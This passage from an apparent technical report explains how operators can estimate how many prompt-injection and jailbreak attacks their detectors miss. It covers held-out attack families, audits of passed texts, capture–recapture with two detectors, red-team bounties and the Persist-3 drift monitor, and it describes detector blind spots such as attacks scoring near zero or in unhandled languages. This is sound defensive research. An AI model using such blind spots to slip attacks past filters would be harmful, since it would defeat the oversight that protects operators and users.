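| Jev | 92.6% | 0.9% | 45.8% |

Temperature scaling made no difference for Prompt Guard 2, because it doesn't change which texts score closest to 0.5. Lan and colleagues took these points from the test results, so an operator could not have chosen them in advance.

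The escalation rates depend partly on the test set. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed so many attacks on its own that even a perfect choice of which inputs to escalate would have sent about 81% of them to the reviewer. In a service that receives few attacks, missed attacks would make up a smaller share of inputs.

The system would still have to escalate a lot of benign text. At the 1% miss rate, it escalated about 43,750 inputs, but the whole test set contained only 41,981 attacks, so at least 1,769 of the escalated inputs were benign. That is at least 31% of all the benign texts. If the same share held on a service with a million mostly benign prompts a day, the reviewer would have to check more than 300,000 of them. GPT-5.5 took an average of 3.9 seconds per input.

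The high FPRs come largely from the reviewer. Lan and colleagues set its threshold at about 0.05 to avoid missing attacks. On the data used to choose that threshold, it missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of benign texts. At 0.5, it flagged only 13.0% of benign texts in the main test, but it would have missed 17.1% of attacks even if it had reviewed every input. A better reviewer could lower the FPR, but it couldn't catch attacks that the first detector passes without escalating.

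Deferral worked better for Kramár and colleagues, who had built their first-stage detector for the kind of request it screened. Enough of its errors fell between the two thresholds for the second check to help. An operator can't tell from benign texts how a new kind of attack will score, or therefore whether the detector's errors on it will also fall between the thresholds.

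## Estimating missed attacks when the attack distribution is unknown

An operator can't estimate the miss rate from benign texts alone. Old attacks, labels on texts the filter passed, a second detector, and people who try to get attacks past the filter can each provide partial evidence.

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing | Detection rate on an unfamiliar attack family | New families resemble those on file | Attackers invent something different |
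| Audit of passed texts | Share of passed texts that are attacks | Reviewers recognise attacks | Attacks are very rare |
| Capture–recapture | Attacks that two detectors both missed | The detectors catch attacks independently | Neither detector can see some attacks |
| Red-team exercises | Whether particular attacks get through | Testers are as capable as real attackers | The operator needs to know how common misses are |
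| Monitoring for new sources | Whether the attacks have changed | The operator has a stream of attacks to watch | New attacks resemble old ones |

### Leaving out whole datasets

In a random train-test split, the test attacks come from the same datasets as the training attacks. A held-out test instead removes a whole dataset or attack family from training, sets the threshold without it, and counts how many of its attacks the filter catches.

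Fomin, whose probe fell from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.912 in such a test, ran it on probes for four language models and found that ordinary splits inflated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The effect on accuracy varied widely between datasets. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset also in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
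| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Mosscap contains only attempts to extract a password, so accuracy on it is the detection rate. The Enron emails are all benign, and the false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them, such as Deepset's, mean little.

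A probe can catch most attacks on average and still miss most of those in one dataset. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught an average of 73% of attacks across six left-out datasets that contain only attacks, but just 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also varied with the guarded model. The probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which target agents that call tools, when it guarded Llama 3.1 8B, but none when it guarded the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B. An operator should therefore report the result for the worst attack family alongside the mean, and run the test on the model in service.

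The tester has to fix the threshold before scoring the left-out attack family. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely from one left-out dataset to the next, so a tester who chose it afterwards would report a detection rate that no operator could have achieved. Using 0.5 every time isn't ideal either, because each retrained detector has its own score scale. A better procedure is to set each detector's threshold on the same benign calibration set.

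### A vendor's test of threshold transfer

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated their own company's filter on 12,111 texts from 16 public datasets. They used a single threshold, chosen to maximise F1 with an overall FPR of at most 1%. To check whether this threshold transferred across datasets, they found the threshold that would give the same FPR on each dataset alone, then calculated the standard deviation of the differences from the shared threshold. They interpret a small standard deviation as evidence that the threshold transfers.

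The spread is hard to interpret because it is measured on the score scale, where a large difference in threshold can have little effect on performance. In a separate check, the thresholds from five training runs were between 0.20 and 0.65, yet F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. A tiny difference can still matter a great deal if many benign texts have nearly the same score. The test also can't measure missed attacks, because it matches only false-positive rates, and it can't include datasets without benign texts.

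At the shared threshold, the filter caught 95.4% of all attacks, but its average detection rate across datasets was 92.7%. On ILION-Bench, which has an unusual role-playing structure, F1 was only 74.6%. The filter had been trained on other texts from every dataset in these tests. When Goehausen and Sousa left each dataset out of training in turn, ILION-Bench again scored far below the average. They give two accounts of how they chose the shared threshold, and in one they used the same predictions they report results on.

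### What held-out families imply about the next one

The rank argument behind conformal p-values also applies to attack families. Suppose an operator tests a detector on K families it was not trained on, and the next family is exchangeable with them. The probability that the detection rate on the next family is lower than on all K is at most 1/(K + 1). With 12 families, that is about 8%. The operator would need 19 families to be 95% sure that the detection rate on the next one will be no lower than the lowest so far.

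Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption here, since attackers develop new families partly because filters catch the old ones. Fomin adds that held-out tests understate the problem when several datasets were built the same way, because leaving one out still leaves similar ones in training. Attackers who adapt to a filter succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest, and neither Fomin nor Goehausen and Sousa tested adaptive attacks.

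An operator who buys a ready-made detector can't remove datasets from its training. The closest substitute is to test the detector on attacks that first appeared after its training ended. Goehausen and Sousa plan a similar test, because the language models on which most detectors are built were probably trained on public attack collections.

### Auditing the texts that passed

In an audit, people inspect a random sample of the texts that the filter passed. If they find no attacks in n texts, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the share of attacks. This is the same calculation as for the minimum number of benign calibration texts. If they find none in 3,000 texts, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up at most 0.1% of the passed texts.

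That bound is uninformative if attacks are only 0.01% of traffic. Even a filter that caught nothing would meet it, and 3,000 inspections of what it let through would find no attacks 74% of the time. In the earlier example, the service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, including 100 attacks, and the filter catches 90 of them. An audit that finds no attacks is compatible with up to about 990 missed attacks a day. Even if reviewers have confirmed all 90 catches, the audit shows only that the detection rate is at least 8%.

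Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for the sample needed to estimate a detection rate. With detection rate D, prevalence π and desired standard error w, a random sample of all traffic needs about

D(1 − D)/(w²π)

labelled texts. For a detection rate of 90%, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a standard error of 5 percentage points, that comes to 360,000. Reviewing every alarm and sampling only the passed texts reduces the number to about 324,000. Reviewers who read 3,000 texts a day would need more than three months, and the attacks could have changed by then.

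Smaller samples also give erratic estimates. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes a case where a random sample contains one error on average. About 37% of the time the sample contains no errors, so the estimate is zero. It contains two or more about 26% of the time, which makes the estimate at least twice the true value.

### Sampling by score

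Importance sampling makes better use of reviewers' time by selecting likely attacks for review more often and correcting the estimate for this. Each attack found counts as 1/q attacks, as in the reviews of passed texts by Vishwakarma and colleagues, but q is now each text's chance of selection. The estimate is right on average as long as that chance is never zero.

Suppose the filter has passed 1,000,000 texts, including 50 attacks, and reviewers can read 2,000. They could draw all 2,000 at random. Or they could draw 1,000 at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring texts and 1,000 at random from the other 990,000. Each attack found in the first group would then count as 10 in the estimate of missed attacks, and each one found in the second would count as 990.

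| Where the 50 missed attacks are | Average number found, random sample | Average number found, sampling by score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in the high-scoring group | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| None in the high-scoring group | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Sampling by score finds 40 times as many attacks in the first case and half as many in the second. The second case is realistic, because most of the attacks that detectors missed in Biswas's tests scored near zero. In that case, reviewers would find no attacks 95% of the time and estimate that none were missed. The other 5% of the time, they would usually find one attack, count it as 990 missed attacks, and overestimate the total twentyfold.

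*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit at Pinterest that estimates the share of views going to content that breaks a given policy. The chance of selecting a post is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant prevents bias by giving low-scoring posts a chance of selection, but it can't guarantee that a modest sample will include a rare low-scoring violation.

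Marchant and Rubinstein update the sampling probabilities after each batch of labels. This helps find more attacks of a kind reviewers have already found, but if the early batches contain no confident misses, the updates won't direct sampling towards them. An operator could instead sample by a signal that doesn't depend on the detector, such as whether an agent contacted a new address after reading the text. This could uncover confident misses that changed the agent's behaviour.

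### When reviewers make mistakes

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which cuts costs but adds another source of error. Write r for the share of violations the labeller recognises, f for the share of harmless items it wrongly marks, and θ for the true share of violations. The measured share is then

rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues point out that when the true share of violations is 0.1%, a false positive rate f of just 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. If f and the true positive rate r are known, subtracting f from the measured share and dividing by r − f gives the true share. For example, with r at 90% and f at 0.1%, a measured share of 0.19% corrects to 0.1%.

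This correction becomes unreliable when attacks are rarer. If only 10 in 1,000,000 passed texts are attacks, the same labeller would wrongly mark about 1,000 harmless texts as attacks, and underestimating f by just 0.001 percentage points would double the corrected estimate. It is safer to have people check every text the labeller marks.

That removes false alarms but does not find attacks that the labeller overlooks, and a language-model labeller may miss the same attacks as the filter. The operator can plant known attacks in the audit sample and count how many the labeller finds, although this measures r only for attacks like the planted ones. Two people can also read the same sample independently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) considers inspectors who overlook defects, and notes that recording which defects both inspectors found allows a method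 called capture–recapture.

### Two detectors and the attacks that both miss

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate what both missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) credits Petersen with devising it in 1896 to count fish entering the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln with independently using it for waterfowl in 1930.

Suppose two detectors screen the same traffic and reviewers check all their alarms. They confirm 80 attacks caught by the first detector and 60 caught by the second, with 48 on both lists. The first detector therefore caught 48 of the second one's 60, or 80%. If it does equally well on attacks that the second one missed, its 80 catches are 80% of all attacks, so the total is 100. In general, with n₁ and n₂ catches and n₁₂ in common, the estimate is

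n₁n₂/n₁₂.

The detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different attacks, so the estimate of 100 implies that neither found the other 8. A variant by Chapman adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which avoids dividing by zero when the detectors have no attacks in common. Here it also gives about 100. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which applies the method to astronomy, lists two conditions for an unbiased estimate: the population must stay the same between searches, and every member must be equally easy to catch.

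The first condition is easy to meet if both detectors screen the same texts, but the second is not easy to meet. Suppose there are fifty more attacks in a language that neither detector can handle. The counts are still 80, 60 and 48, so the estimate is still 100 attacks, with a standard error of about 4, but the detectors have now missed 58 of 150 attacks instead of 8 of 100.

The estimate of missed attacks can be too low even when no attack is completely invisible to the detectors. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks are easy to detect and 50 are hard. The first detector catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the second catches 80% and 20%. On average they catch 60 and 50 attacks, with 39 in common, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 39, or about 77. Together the detectors catch 71 attacks and miss 29, but the operator would conclude that they missed about 6.

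If the detectors specialise in different attacks, their overlap is small and the estimate is too high. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that wrongly assuming equal chances of capture can bias the result in arbitrary ways. More data of the same kind won't reveal the bias. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for these estimates, explains that the total is not identifiable without an assumption that limits the dependence between lists.

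*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes counting only the members of a population whose chance of capture exceeds some minimum. For a filter, the operator would estimate only the number of attacks that at least one detector has a reasonable chance of catching, and leave the number of other attacks unknown.

Another option is to replace one detector with a random sample. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), on counting disease cases, uses such a sample to make the two searches independent. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls this kind of design the only sure way to make them independent. The share of sampled attacks that the remaining detector catches is then a direct estimate of its detection rate. This estimate accounts for attacks that no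 detector can see, if reviewers recognise them.

However, a random sample contains few attacks when attacks are rare, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. If 1 text in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 100,000 texts contains about ten. If the filter caught eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 44% to 97%.

### Red teams and bounties

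A red team or a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, can find attacks that detectors and audits miss. A confirmed bypass proves that the filter has a weakness but doesn't show how often real attackers use it, because testers choose attacks that are likely to succeed, regardless of how common they are in traffic.

The number of attacks submitted to a public challenge mostly reflects how many people took part and how hard they tried. LLMail-Inject, a challenge to attack an email assistant, collected more than 460,000 attacks, according to *CourtGuard* (2025), which tests a detector on a sample of them. We can't infer from that number how many attacks an ordinary email assistant receives.

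The number of reports submitted to a software bounty programme can rise quickly even if the software has not become less secure. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty programme after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The bounty platform HackerOne paused another programme in March 2026 because it had too many reports to review.

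A red team's failure to find a bypass is also hard to interpret, because the filter may be strong or the testers may have lacked time or imagination. To compare two versions of a filter, the operator can give equally skilled testers the same goals and number of hours for each. The operator can also build a new attack family from a confirmed bypass and hold it out for testing, to measure whether a later fix works on variations of that bypass.

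### Noticing that the attacks have changed

Even good estimates go out of date when attackers switch methods. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* introduces Persist-3, a monitor that raises an alarm when recent jailbreaks no longer match any known source. A source here is an attack method applied to a particular guarded model. Persist-3 works in five steps:

1. It measures how far a new prompt's activations lie from the centre of each known source, allowing for how much that source varies.
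2. It converts each distance into a conformal p-value, using held-out prompts from that source. A small p-value means that the prompt doesn't look like that source.
3. For each source, it averages −ln p over the last ten prompts.
4. It takes the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the best-matching source.
5. It raises an alarm when this smallest average is at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

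If a stream comes from a known source, its average for that source should be about 1. The threshold in the main experiment was 2.556. Suppose there are two known sources, with averages of 4.1 and 1.2. The second average is below the threshold, so the stream fits the second source and there is no alarm. If the averages become 4.0 and 2.9 and stay there for three prompts, both are above the threshold, so the stream fits neither source and Persist-3 raises an alarm.

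The averaging comes before the minimum, so all ten prompts must fit a single source. A switch between two known sources can cause a false alarm while the window contains both. After 12 prompts from the new source, the old one no longer affects the decision. Requiring three crossings in a row filters out chance crossings, which allows a lower threshold. In tests on short streams, this raised detection of unseen sources from 37.6% with a single crossing to 46.6%.

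The main experiment set the threshold by capping false alarms at 1% of validation streams from one known source and 5% of those that switched between two known sources. The tests covered 11 attack methods and four guarded models, leaving out one method at a time. Every test stream had 1,000 prompts. Streams for measuring detection switched halfway through from a known source to the left-out one, while streams for measuring false alarms contained only known sources.

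| | Persist-3 | Cumulative method |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen sources detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 33.5% to 62.7% | 49.0% to 79.3% |
| False alarms, one known source | 0 of 1,835 streams | 0 of 1,835 streams |
| False alarms, switch between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The cumulative method accumulates evidence from the start of the stream, so weak signs of a new source can build up. It did better than Persist-3 on both detection and false alarms. Persist-3's advantage is that old traffic stops influencing it after a known number of prompts, which also makes its behaviour easier to analyse mathematically.

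Persist-3 missed more than half of the unseen sources, mainly those that resembled a known one. Across the 11 methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98. If a new source produces p-values with the same distribution as a known source, no monitor that relies on those p-values can tell them apart.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* also tests the monitors alongside two filters, using recorded attacks on Llama 2. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that the system blocked or escalated:

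| Filter | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points rest on the assumption that escalation always prevents the harmful answer. Achieving them required escalating another 8% to 16% of the prompts in those streams.

All of these results depend on the stream containing only attack prompts. In ordinary traffic, most prompts are benign and may look unlike every known attack, so Persist-3 could raise alarms constantly. Escalating everything after an alarm would also affect harmless users. An operator could run the monitor only on confirmed attacks, but most of those are attacks the filter caught. Attacks from a new source that the filter misses entirely would never enter the stream.

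### A validation record

These methods measure different things, so an operator should record their results separately instead of combining them into a single miss rate.

| Entry | Method that supplies it | Details to keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, with an upper limit | Order-statistic rule on benign texts | Sample size, environment and date |
| Detection rate by attack family, with the mean and the worst | Held-out testing | Frozen threshold and left-out datasets |
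| Upper limit on attacks among passed texts | Random audit | Number inspected and share of planted attacks found |
| Estimated attacks missed by both detectors | Capture–recapture | Both counts, the overlap and likely shared blind spots |
| Confirmed bypasses | Red team or bounty | Testers' hours, goals and the filter version |
| Alarms for new attack sources | Persist-3 or the cumulative method | Known sources and the stream monitored |
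| Untested kinds of input | Comparison of test sets with the service's traffic | Plans for testing them |

Goehausen and Sousa list inputs they did not test their filter on, including spoken prompts, very long documents, and legal, clinical and financial texts. A law firm considering the filter would learn more from that list than from the overall detection rate of 95.4%.

The record applies to one combination of detector version, guarded model and threshold. If any of these changes, the operator should measure the FPR and the held-out detection rates again before deploying the change. After an alarm for a new source, the operator should collect labelled examples of the new attacks and measure how many the filter catches.
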